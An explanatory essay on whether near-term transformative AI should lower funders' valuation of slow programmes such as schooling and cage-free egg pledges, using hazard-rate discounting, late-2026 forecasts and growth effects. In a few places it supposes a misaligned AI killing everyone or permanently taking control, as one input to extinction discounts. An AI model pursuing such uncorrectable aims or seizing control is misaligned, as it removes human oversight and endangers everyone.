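# Whether imminent transformative AI undercuts long-horizon investment in other causes

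## What the argument claims and how soon the change may come

Many well-regarded ways of doing good, such as cutting emissions, training scientists and improving young children's schooling, cost money now and bring most of their benefit decades later. Since at least 2022, some people who fund or study such work have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) weakens the case for it, because AI may change the world so deeply and so soon that the later benefits never arrive or no longer matter.

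A donor has enough money for one of two programmes. One buys pain-relief medicine for people who are ill this year. The other improves a primary school, where a six-year-old who starts in 2027 will be 29 in 2050, and most of the benefit comes from what that pupil earns from about then on. Suppose the school does three times as much good per dollar as the medicine if the world carries on roughly as it is, so the donor should fund the school. If AI reduces the school's expected benefit by more than two thirds, however, the medicine does more expected good per dollar. The donor therefore has to judge how likely a great change is before 2050 and how much of the school's benefit would survive it.

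The school is a long-horizon investment, meaning spending or work whose benefits come mostly ten or more years later. The great change is the arrival of transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most readers take it to mean something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars.

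A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they give for when transformative AI will arrive, and people call timelines short when they point to the next ten years or so. Most published forecasts instead give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly all mental work as well as skilled people. AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world, so the two could arrive years apart. The transition is the period in which transformative AI arrives and spreads, whether suddenly or over decades.

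### Three forms of the argument

The hopeful version of the argument assumes that developers build an AI far more capable than any person, and that it is aligned, meaning that it does what people want. The AI then finds a cure for malaria, makes meat without animals and makes everybody rich. A pupil in 2050 would be well off whether or not their school was any good, so a donor's money spent on improving the school would have bought a benefit that was coming anyway.

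In the pessimistic form of the argument, a misaligned AI, with aims of its own that people cannot correct, kills everyone or takes control permanently, and nobody is left to earn the higher wage. Abundance and extinction have much the same effect on a donor's calculations. Tristan Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, treated them together, assuming that slow programmes yield nothing after AGI because people are either living beyond scarcity or dead.

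However, the risk of extinction alone rarely settles the donor's choice. A 10% chance of extinction before 2050 reduces the school's value by about a tenth, to 2.7 times that of the medicine. To switch for that reason alone, the donor would need to put the chance above two thirds. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that humans are extinct five years after AGI at 1%, though some researchers would put it far higher.

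A more modest form of the argument assumes only that AI will change prices, jobs, laws and politics so much that plans made in 2026 will not achieve their aims. For example, a school might train good bookkeepers for an economy that no longer hires any. People who argue this way often advise saving the money and waiting until things settle. This form needs the fewest assumptions, but it proves less than it seems to. A donor who cannot tell whether AI will make schooling more or less valuable has no reason to raise or lower their estimate of its value. And if upheaval spoils plans in general, it also spoils many plans for work on AI, since much of that work concerns systems that will soon be out of date.

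All three treat the transition as a bottleneck. They assume that everything of value afterwards depends on how the transition goes, and that only direct work on AI affects how it goes. Both assumptions are open to doubt. If the transition takes thirty years, or reaches Malawi long after California, the school will keep producing benefits through much of it. And if educated citizens and competent governments help a country cope with upheaval, then some ordinary long-horizon work also affects how the transition goes.

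### Undercut or outweighed

AI undercuts other work when it lowers the value of that work. If the other work keeps its value but an hour or a dollar spent on AI does more good, the other work is only outweighed. In the donor's case, undercutting would lower the school's score from 3 to, say, 0.5, whereas outweighing would leave it at 3 while a grant for AI safety research scores 30.

Hayley Clatterbuck, of the research group Rethink Priorities, has defended other causes against the charge that AI undercuts them, but deliberately set aside whether work on AI outweighs them, as too large a question to take on at the same time. Readers objected that this skipped the argument that actually persuades people. They said that if work on AI matters more than nearly everything else, nobody needs to know how much value other projects have left. Clatterbuck agreed that the question of undercutting would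 lose its importance if other projects were "never undercut but always outweighed", but doubted that this is true in general. Clatterbuck added that a good decision also depends on where other funders are putting their money and on what a given person does well.

The readers are right about donors who can give to anything and already believe that AI work does many times more good per dollar. For those donors the question is settled. It is still open for a health ministry, a climate fund, or a foundation whose charter ties it to the poor, and for anyone who thinks that current safety research achieves little or speeds up the technology it is meant to make safe. They all still have to choose between schools and medicines, and that choice depends on how much imminent transformative AI would undercut each.

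One reader proposed a milder claim, that AI takes away 50 to 90% of the expected value of other work. After a 50% loss, the school is still the donor's better buy, at 1.5 times the value of the medicine, but after a 90% loss it falls to 0.3 times. The milder claim is therefore strong enough to change some choices, but a person who accepts it still does not know which ones.

Clatterbuck agreed that the prospect of AI solving a problem can greatly reduce the value of many projects, but rejected any flat percentage discount because AI can also make a project more valuable. For example, making it harder to buy the ingredients of biological weapons is currently a good investment but not a great one, because the main obstacle for attackers is a lack of knowledge. If AI supplies that knowledge, controlling the materials becomes much more important.

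Another reader was sceptical that this happens often, which seems right as a default. Donors picked their favourite programmes using estimates that didn't account for AI, and programmes that came top under one set of assumptions are more likely to slip than to rise when the assumptions change. Anyone who says AI makes a programme more valuable should be able to name the mechanism, as Clatterbuck did for weapons materials.

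### Where timelines stood in late 2026

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research that year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up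 its AI ones. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Much of that jump depends on one report. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. Several simpler extrapolations also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast does not depend only on METR's estimate, but a lower estimate would make the forecast date later.

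Metaculus users forecast a slightly later date. In late October 2026, their median estimate for the first general AI was November 2030, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, gives much later dates. (Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting world events.) Under its strict definition, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If it does come, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters'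 median date is 2047. So even on the experts' figures, the slowest of these forecasts, the donor faces roughly a 40% chance (80% × 50%) that AGI comes by 2050, before the pupil turns 29.

When asked how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, the same experts gave on average a 24% chance that it will be comparable to that of agriculture, and another 11% that it will be comparable to that of the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of a change on about the scale that defines transformative AI, ten years before the experts' median date for AGI. Because the panel's test of capability is strict, its timelines probably suggest a later upheaval than its members expect.

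The record of earlier forecasts can help the donor judge how far to trust these claims. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months took between six and 18. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the middle estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several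 years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, and most of the other medians were fairly close. The AI Futures Project overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of their scenario's pace, a figure they raised in July to about 75%. The overall record justifies moving the survey panel's dates earlier, but not adopting the November forecast in full.

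An early date for AGI does not by itself mean an early end to the problems that donors work on. The forecasts that proved too slow were about test scores, mathematics and company revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Even after AGI, the change may take time to reach people. Metaculus users expect world output to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI, more than double the usual pace, but they also expect about 6.5% of people to still live in extreme poverty. Only 35 people made each of those two forecasts.

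### Who is pressing funders to act on it

Cook wrote a post for donors to global health and animal welfare that grew out of the research for Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). The post divides the donors' options into fast and slow interventions. Fast ones, such as pain relief or paying people to eat less meat for a while, deliver nearly all their benefit within about a year. Slow ones, such as schooling and animal welfare laws, deliver it over many years, and they include most of the programmes these donors rate highest. Cook advised donors to shift some money towards fast interventions as AGI grows more likely, so that a funder who puts the chance of AGI next year at 50% would spend more on them than one who puts it at 10%.

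Others took up the theme within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* described a community split between people who work on AI safety because they expect transformative AI and people in other causes who act as if it were not coming. It argued that health and animal projects that cannot withstand a transformation in the next 10 to 15 years are unlikely to be the best use of resources. By May 2025 the hopeful form of the argument had appeared in a headline, *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, and one reader replied that doubt about the timing is a main reason to keep funding poverty and animal work. That October, MacAskill (2025) proposed in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the movement take on the whole AI transition, including neglected questions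 such as the welfare of AI systems, rather than fade away or retreat to its classic causes.

In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Chris Conrad (2026), who gives grants for alternatives to meat, complained that colleagues had still barely adjusted four years after Cook's post. Conrad puts the chance of AGI or transformative AI within one to six years at 50% or more. Conrad's colleagues were preparing for new money from people made rich by AI, but not for AI changing the problems themselves. Conrad compared this with 2024, when Trump had about an even chance of winning the election and few health and climate funders had prepared for the cuts that followed.

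A reader found it odd that anyone could move so far towards short timelines without considering leaving for AI work. This is the outweighing argument again. Conrad agreed that people should consider it but expected few to go, because grantmakers know their own fields and would often be worse at funding AI work than people already in that field. The advice was for those who stay. For example, if AI is about to speed up research on growing meat from cells, laboratory work will soon be less of an obstacle and food regulation more of one, so a funder of meat alternatives should already be spending more on changing the rules.

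## Discounting later benefits by the chance that AI changes the world first

To discount the school's later benefits, the donor multiplies each year's benefit by the chance that the transition has not happened by then. A single forecast date is not enough to work out those chances. The calculation is simple, and most of the problems come from the inputs people choose.

### From a forecast date to a yearly chance

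Take someone whose median date for transformative AI is n years away, so that they see even odds of its arriving by then. Suppose also that the chance is the same in every year, given that the transition has not happened yet. That yearly chance is the hazard rate, h. The world gets through one year without a transition with probability 1 − h, and through n years with probability (1 − h)^n. Setting this equal to one half and solving for h gives

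h = 1 − 2^(−1/n).

For a median five years away, h is 1 − 0.871, or about 13%. A ten-year median gives 6.7% and a twenty-year median 3.4%.

Some published medians need adjusting before they go into the formula. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so using n = 24 gives 2.8% a year, which is too high. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 was about 40%. That leaves a 60% chance that AGI does not arrive within 24 years, which gives a hazard of 1 − 0.6^(1/24), or 2.1% a year. For any point on a forecast, a probability p of arrival within t years gives h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/t).

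### What the hazard takes from a benefit

Let b(t) be the benefit a programme would bring in year t if transformative AI never came. Let ρ be the ordinary discount rate, which economists usually build from impatience and economic growth by the Ramsey rule. S(t) is the survival probability, the chance that the transition has not happened by year t, and k is the persistence share, the fraction of the yearly benefit that continues afterwards. The programme is then worth

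V = ∫ b(t) · e^(−ρt) · [S(t) + (1 − S(t))k] dt.

The bracket averages over two cases. With probability S(t), the transition has not happened and the whole benefit arrives. With probability 1 − S(t), it has happened and only the share k arrives. The integral adds up these expected benefits over the years.

With a constant hazard, S(t) is e^(−ht). If nothing survives the transition (k = 0), the hazard adds to the discount rate. With ρ = 4% and h = 10%, a permanent benefit of one unit a year is worth 1/0.04 = 25 units without AI and 1/0.14 = 7.1 units with it, a loss of 71%. The value of a bednet that protects a child from malaria for three years falls from 2.83 units to 2.45, a loss of 13%. (Here h is a continuous rate, which is slightly higher than the yearly chance. For a five-year median, the two are 13.9% and 13%. Treating the 10% as a yearly chance would change these losses by about one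 percentage point.)

If a share k of the benefit survives whatever happens, only the rest is exposed to the hazard, and the bracket becomes k + (1 − k)S(t). Every loss is therefore multiplied by 1 − k, so a permanent benefit loses (1 − k) × h/(ρ + h). When half the benefit survives (k = 0.5), that loss is 36%.

That expression also includes the ordinary discount rate, and patient funders lose a larger share of a benefit's value. With the same 10% hazard and k = 0, a funder who discounts at 1% a year loses 91% of the value of a permanent benefit, while one who discounts at 10% loses half, because the impatient funder already gave distant years little weight.

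The answer also depends heavily on which forecast of AI's arrival is used. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists five expected arrival dates. Two well-known sets of scenario writers said 2027. Metaculus users said 2032 in April and 2030 by October. Two models based on computing power gave 2033 and 2040, and a survey of AI researchers gave 2047. The table treats each date as a median counted from 2026 and shows the share of value lost with ρ = 4% and k = 0. For the school, it assumes the pupil's extra earnings start 23 years after the donor pays and last for 40 years.

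| Arrival date | Yearly chance | Loss on a three-year benefit | Loss on a permanent benefit | Loss on the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 57% | 95% | over 99% |
| 2032 | 11% | 15% | 74% | 98% |
| 2033 | 9% | 13% | 71% | 96% |
| 2040 | 5% | 7% | 55% | 83% |
| 2047 | 3% | 5% | 45% | 70% |

The school loses more of its value than a permanent benefit would because it produces no benefits in the early years. Its loss passes the donor's two-thirds limit at a hazard of about 3% a year, which puts the median transition date about 23 years away. So if nothing survives the transition, the donor funds the medicine instead at every date in the table. At the survey panel's hazard of 2.1%, the school keeps 46% of its value, which is 1.4 times the medicine's, and the donor keeps funding it.

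With k = 0.5, however, the school is worth at least 1.5 times the medicine's original value, even if the transition comes next week. Any k above one third keeps the school ahead at any arrival date. Estimating k may therefore be more useful to a donor than spending months comparing forecasts of when the transition will arrive.

### Borrowed from mortality and climate

The method goes back to Yaari (1965), who asked in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* how people should spread their spending over a life of unknown length. In the version given by Milevsky (2011) in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, the consumer maximizes the expected total of e^(−ρt)·u(c(t)) up to the date of death, where u(c(t)) is the satisfaction from spending c(t) in year t. Taking the expectation means multiplying each year's satisfaction by the chance of being alive that year. Replacing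 death with the transition gives the formula above with k = 0. If the consumer also cares about heirs, money left to them corresponds to k.

Climate economists later applied the idea to humanity as a whole. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, discounted future people's welfare only for the chance that humanity will no longer exist. It set this discount at 0.1% a year, which implies an almost one in ten chance of extinction over a century. The British Treasury makes a larger allowance. It discounts public projects at 3.5% a year, and Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), a consultancy's review of the rate, gives the formula as r = δ + L + μg, where L stands for catastrophic risk and contributes one percentage point.

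A 10% hazard for AI is a hundred times Stern's allowance for extinction. People who propose it are usually estimating the chance that AI changes the world, not claiming that extinction is a hundred times likelier than Stern thought. The difference matters when people apply the discount.

### The discount in use

Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who mostly work on AI, applied this discount to animal welfare in a two-to-three-day review for Anima International, a charity that presses food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. An existing estimate for the charity's Polish branch put the median time that companies' pledges would stay relevant at 37 years. Vaintrob and West discounted this by roughly 10% a year for AI, and the median fell to 9. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure, since a pledge with a 90% chance of lasting through each year lasts 9 years on average (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73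 and so on). If every year of a pledge is worth the same, the pledges lose about three quarters of their value.

Vaintrob and West called the schedule oversimplified and did not strongly endorse it, though they were fairly sure that some such discount is worth making. They also suggested a cruder rule of ignoring any benefit that arrives after ten years. Under either rule, a steady benefit that starts immediately counts for about ten years' worth. But the cut-off makes the school worthless, while a 10% hazard leaves a one-in-ten chance that the transition has not happened by the time the pupil's extra earnings begin.

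One reader, who expected AI to automate all remote work in about 20 years, preferred a rate of 3%. That gives 33 years of benefit, close to the estimate that Vaintrob and West had set out to correct. The same reader applied the cut-off to a charity that installs electric stunners so that shrimps die with less pain. A stunner starts working about 1.6 years after a donation, and the reader had counted ten years of benefit. A ten-year cut-off removes only 16% of that benefit, but a five-year one removes 66%. So the delay before a programme starts to work matters as well as how long it lasts.

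Rethink Priorities uses such a discount to allocate a larger sum. In May 2026 it launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. At launch, its model reduced the cost-effectiveness of everything except work on AI by 40%. Marcus Davis, the group's chief executive, got the figure by informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies, and adding his own judgement. He called it an approximation and hoped to replace it with one based on a proper survey of experts.

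A reader doubted that 46% of the money should go to ordinary animal welfare work, given the pace of AI. Davis replied that raising the discount to 90% would hardly change the animal share. AI work would not gain much either, and the total for global catastrophes would fall, because the discount also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear war. Davis attributed this to how the model combines attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and competing moral views.

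Applying the same percentage cut to every programme outside AI also cannot change their order, so it cannot shift money from slow work to fast work, which is the main purpose of a hazard rate. With ρ = 4% and k = 0, a permanent benefit loses 40% if the median date is 26 years away, but a three-year benefit loses 40% only if the median is less than two years away, so no single forecast justifies the same cut for both. Davis saw this problem and thought that separating lower effectiveness from a lower chance of any effect, period by period, would probably matter more than getting the 40% exactly right.

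The model has since changed. By November, Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* described a separate AI multiplier for each fund, which can exceed 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, these multipliers are fixed inputs that do not vary with a donor's moral outlook. The model now handles extinction separately. This is a clear improvement, though a single multiplier still does not distinguish a fund's quick grants from its slow ones.

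### Extinction and transformation need separate numbers

Before that change, the 40% was explained in two ways. Davis said that it covered both extinction and the chance that AI makes other work irrelevant. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, the announcement of a first payout of more than $700,000, tied the discount to a near-term AI catastrophe. A donor cannot judge the number without knowing which meaning applies, because a 40% discount is very pessimistic if it covers only catastrophe but could be rather mild if it covers every way AI might disrupt a programme.

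After extinction, the persistence share k is zero for every programme. After a transition that people survive, k varies by programme and could be anything from zero to more than one. Suppose a fraction x of possible transitions end in extinction, and a programme keeps a share m of its benefit in the rest. Its overall persistence share is then k = (1 − x)m. With h = 10%, ρ = 4% and m = 0.5, a permanent benefit loses 36% of its value if extinction is impossible and 39% if one transition in ten ends in extinction. If the funder treats every transition as an extinction, the loss is 71%. Nearly all of the increase from 36% to 71% comes from assigning zero benefit to transitions that people would survive.

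The yearly risk of extinction is small even on worrying estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes this century at one in six. Spread evenly over a hundred years, that is 0.18% a year, which reduces the value of a permanent benefit by about 4% at ρ = 4%. Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone within a decade will get a much larger reduction but should say so, because a funder who thinks extinction unlikely will want to remove that part of the discount and keep the rest.

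The timing of extinction can also differ. Growiec and Prettner model extinction that follows at once when a misaligned AI takes over, and extinction that comes later, through an accident or because the AI has gained some new ability. In the later case, people are still alive for years after the transition, and the school may still be doing some good. Starting the extinction hazard on the date AI arrives then makes the discount too steep.

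### The zero after the transition

Vaintrob and West's advice to animal advocates came close to Cook's assumption that slow programmes bring nothing after AGI. They recommended counting no benefits after the transition unless the advocates have a specific and convincing reason to think the effect will last. Their example was a promise by McDonald's to use only cage-free eggs, because the company and the egg industry might not exist after the transition.

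A reader objected by describing six versions of 2050. In three of them the promise is worthless, because people are gone, eat something else, or no longer want McDonald's. In the other three it still matters, because McDonald's survives a radical change, AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, or AGI never comes. The reader did not see why the first three were obviously more likely.

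But only one of the three hopeful scenarios is evidence about k. In one of the others there is no AGI, and in the other AI is no more important than the internet. The transition has not happened in either, so S(t) already gives them full credit. In the remaining scenario, everything changes and McDonald's still keeps its promise. West had a strong answer to this case. Companies have treated a rise of about 40% in egg prices as enough of an excuse to drop their pledges, and the upheaval of the whole economy would give them a better one. In a world where McDonald's can run without staff, somebody will probably have found something more profitable than battery cages, though it may be crueller.

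Another reader pointed out that most of today's customers would still be alive ten years after the transition, with much the same tastes. That makes it more likely that people would still buy eggs, but the pledge could remain in place without making a difference. As the reader also noted, people made rich by automation might happily pay for cage-free eggs without a campaign.

A k near zero looks about right for this pledge. The case for applying it to all long-horizon work is much weaker, because the reasons concern corporate promises and do not apply to, say, a child who avoided brain damage from lead. Whether an investment keeps its value has to be argued case by case. When the transition is close, S(t) is almost zero by the time the school's benefits start, so the school is worth about 3k times as much as the medicine. A donor who sets k to zero when it is really 0.4 would therefore reject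 the school, even though it is worth about 1.2 times as much as the medicine.

Rethink Priorities' Davis gave one more reason for a higher k. A fund's managers can see AI coming and change their plans, so a grant to the fund does not commit the money to what the fund does today. The reader who had questioned the animal share replied that organisations mostly keep doing what they know. Both points seem fair, and they suggest that money a manager can still redirect has a higher k than money already spent on a particular campaign.

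### Counting AI twice

Analysts can easily count the same risk more than once, most often because the discount rate already includes it. The 3.5% rate that British officials start from includes one percentage point for catastrophes, and the 4% rate that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses includes an allowance for the chance that the future will be unlike the present. If part of either allowance was meant to cover AI, adding a full AI hazard to the rate counts that part twice.

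Rethink Priorities' tools have let users count AI twice in several ways. *How the Donor Compass model works*, its guide to the public version of the model, explains that the user sets a weight for each future period. In the guide's example, benefits in the first five years count in full, those 20 to 100 years away count for 70%, and those more than 500 years away count for 10%. A separate setting discounts everything except work on AI risk. A user who lowers the later weights because AI may have changed everything by then, and also fills in the AI setting, discounts for the same risk twice. For a permanent benefit, a 10% hazard leaves 29% of the value at ρ = 4% and k = 0. A further 40% cut for the same risk leaves 17%.

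The first of these discounts matters less for programmes whose benefits come quickly. In the guide's example for GiveWell's fund, 90% of the benefit from saving lives falls in the first five years, so the weights on later years barely reduce the total.

AI could still enter the November version of the model in three places: the AI multiplier, the separate treatment of extinction, and the "wash-out" discount for effects that fade or for a future that turns out smaller than expected. It could also enter through the benefit estimates. If an analyst has already lowered the pupil's expected wages in 2050 because AI will be doing much of the work, then b(t) includes the loss, and a low k would subtract it again. Analysts can avoid this double counting by estimating b(t) and ρ for a world without transformative AI and accounting for AI only through S(t) and k.

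### Averaging the hazards

The most serious mistake is to average forecasters' annual hazard rates, though doing so seems reasonable. Suppose the donor trusts two forecasters equally, and one estimates a hazard of 20% a year while the other estimates 1%. The average is 10.5% a year, which gives a survival probability of about 4% over 30 years.

But 10.5% is only the average of the two hazards the donor considers possible, 20% and 1%. If the hazard is 20%, the chance of 30 years without a transition is about 0.1%. If it is 1%, the chance is 74%. The average of those chances is 37%, nine times the first answer. Averaging the hazards first gives too low an answer because the chance of going that long without a transition falls exponentially as the hazard rises.

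How the school compares with the medicine depends on which quantity the donor averages. With ρ = 4% and k = 0, averaging the hazard leaves the school with 3% of its value, about a tenth of the medicine's value. Averaging the survival probabilities leaves it with 35%, slightly more than the medicine's value. Switching from the first method to the second therefore takes a donor from dismissing the school to being nearly indifferent between the two, with no change in beliefs. The choice of method matters less for a permanent benefit that starts at once, which loses 72% of its value under the first method and 52% under the second.

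The hazard is 10.5% in the first year. Each year without a transition is evidence against the forecaster who said 20%. After ten such years, the chance that this forecaster was right is only about 11%, so the hazard has fallen to 3%. After 30 years, it is barely above 1%.

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in discount rates. In 1998 Weitzman showed that if people are unsure which constant rate is correct, the rate they should use falls over time towards the lowest one they think possible. The high rates have by then reduced the distant future to almost nothing, so only the low ones still affect the total. In 2001 Weitzman gave a formula for the case where the uncertainty follows a gamma distribution, a hump or slope with a long right-hand tail. As Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, set it out, the rate in year t is

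r(t) = α/(β + t),

where α and β fix the shape of the distribution and α/β is its mean. The formula works for hazards too. With α = 1 and β = 10, the hazard starts at 10%, falls to 5% after ten years and to 2.5% after thirty. The survival probability is 10/(10 + t), which is 25% after 30 years, whereas a constant 10% would leave 5%.

Climate policy gives an idea of how much this can matter. Dong and colleagues estimated the time preferences of 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculated a social cost of carbon for each person. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm from emitting a little more carbon dioxide. The average of these estimates was 5.6 times the estimate for a person with average preferences. The median was $7 per tonne of carbon and the mean was $31, because a minority of very patient people pulled the mean up. The British government's discount rate also declines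 for projects that run beyond 30 years.

Averaging people's discount rates involves a choice about whose preferences count, whereas averaging survival probabilities is ordinary probability, because forecasters are all estimating the same fact, when AI will arrive. Dong and colleagues note an argument by the economists Freeman and Groom that when experts are all estimating one fact, the right measure of uncertainty is the error in their average, which is smaller than the spread of their opinions. If AI forecasters made independent mistakes, pooling many forecasts would cancel much of the disagreement, and the hazard would decline more slowly than Weitzman's formula implies. But forecasters read the same reports and each other's work, so their mistakes are probably not independent, and most of the spread should remain.

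Real forecasts already include a declining hazard. The Metaculus dates for general AI imply a yearly chance of arrival of about 19% until March 2028, 14% from then until the median date in November 2030, and 11% from then until October 2036, when the cumulative probability reaches 75%. A constant hazard fitted to the median would put the 75% date almost two years too early.

The hazard can also rise over time. A 65-year-old in Milevsky's example has about a 0.8% chance of dying in the first year. If the hazard stayed at that level, the chance of living another 35 years would be about 75%, but because it climbs with age, the chance is only 5%. Someone who thinks AI developers still have several steps to complete should expect the hazard from AI to follow a similar pattern for a while, starting low and rising as the steps are finished. For that person, a constant rate discounts a bednet's benefits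 too heavily, because most of them come before the hazard gets high.

The method can handle both shapes, since the integral works with any S(t). A funder can take each year's survival probability directly from a forecast instead of using a single hazard rate. Where forecasters disagree, the funder should calculate the programme's value under each forecast, then average the values. The calculation is also worth redoing as time passes. The donor with the two forecasters, if still waiting in 2036, should use 3% rather than 10.5%, and may find that the school has become the better buy even with k = 0.

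## How faster economic growth changes the value of later benefits

A benefit that lasts in full through the transition to transformative AI can still be worth less, because the people who receive it may have become rich. An extra $100 a year matters far more to someone who earns $1,000 than to someone who earns $100,000. If AI makes a pupil rich, the extra income from attending a better school will do less good, even if the amount is unchanged.

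### The Ramsey rule term by term

Economists build this effect into the discount rate with the Ramsey rule,

r = δ + ηg.

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which someone discounts benefits simply because they come later. The variable g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. Doubling a person's income halves the good that an extra dollar does them if η = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2. The British Treasury's rate, for example, includes 0.5 percentage points for time preference and 2 for growth (η = 1 and g = 2%), in addition to the allowance for catastrophes.

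Ignoring δ, an extra dollar in t years is worth (1 + g)^(−ηt) times as much as a dollar today. The table applies this to a dollar that arrives in ten years.

| Yearly growth | Income after ten years | Value of the dollar, η = 1 | Value of the dollar, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 times today's | 82 cents | 67 cents |
| 7.4% | 2.0 times | 49 cents | 24 cents |
| 15% | 4.0 times | 25 cents | 6 cents |
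| 30% | 13.8 times | 7 cents | 0.5 cents |

The second row uses the Metaculus forecast for world growth five years after AGI. The 15% comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), in which American growth reaches that rate by 2030 in the most extreme of three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues don't estimate how likely that scenario is, and their model stops in 2030, so a decade of 15% growth goes well beyond what they calculated. The 30% comes from *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which uses that growth rate to define transformative AI that goes well.

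The choice of η matters as much as the growth rate. According to Chow and colleagues, economists usually pick values that correspond to an η between 0.5 and 5. Across that range, at 15% growth, the dollar is worth from 50 cents down to about a tenth of a cent.

The ordinary discount rate ρ already includes normal growth, so a donor should count only the extra growth from AI, most naturally in the persistence share k. If the pupil is R times as rich after the transition as they would have been without AI, and the school still adds the same number of dollars to their income, then k = R^(−η).

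The school stays ahead while k is above one third. If η = 1, the medicine can overtake it only once the pupil is more than three times as rich as they would have been without AI, which takes about nine years of growth at 15% instead of 2%. If η = 2, the medicine can overtake the school after less than five years of this faster growth.

But researchers usually estimate the effect of schooling on wages as a percentage. If a better school raises wages by 10% and wages triple, the gain in dollars triples too, and k becomes R^(1−η). With η = 1, k equals one however rich the pupil gets, so growth doesn't reduce the value of the benefit. With η = 2, k is 1/R, and the school again loses its guaranteed lead once the pupil is three times as rich. A donor who models the benefit as a fixed sum may therefore reject a school they would fund if they modeled the benefit as a percentage.

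### Whose income grows

The g in the Ramsey rule is growth in the consumption of the people who receive the benefit, so world output is a poor substitute when the gains are unequal. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, American output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Wages in office, sales, management and professional jobs are 11.5% below their path without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34% above it. If η = 1 and people live on their wages, an extra dollar is worth 13% more to an accountant than it would have been without AI, and about 25% less to an electrician.

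When growth is uneven, discounting by average income understates the value of later benefits, even if the average covers only the people a programme serves. Suppose a programme gives money to two equally large villages, and AI makes one of them eight times as rich but leaves the other as it was. With η = 1, a dollar is then worth 12.5 cents in the first village and a full dollar in the second, or 56 cents on average. Calculating from average income, which is 4.5 times as high, would give only 22 cents. Most of the remaining value comes from the people whom growth has missed, so a charity that can find them should apply little or no growth discount. How many such people there would be depends on how far the gains from AI reach the world's poor.

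### Health benefits

The growth term, ηg, reflects the fact that extra money is worth less to people as they get richer. Health does not lose value in the same way, since a year without back pain is about as good for a rich person as for a poor one. A donor who counts benefits in years of healthy life should therefore leave out ηg and apply only time preference and the hazard.

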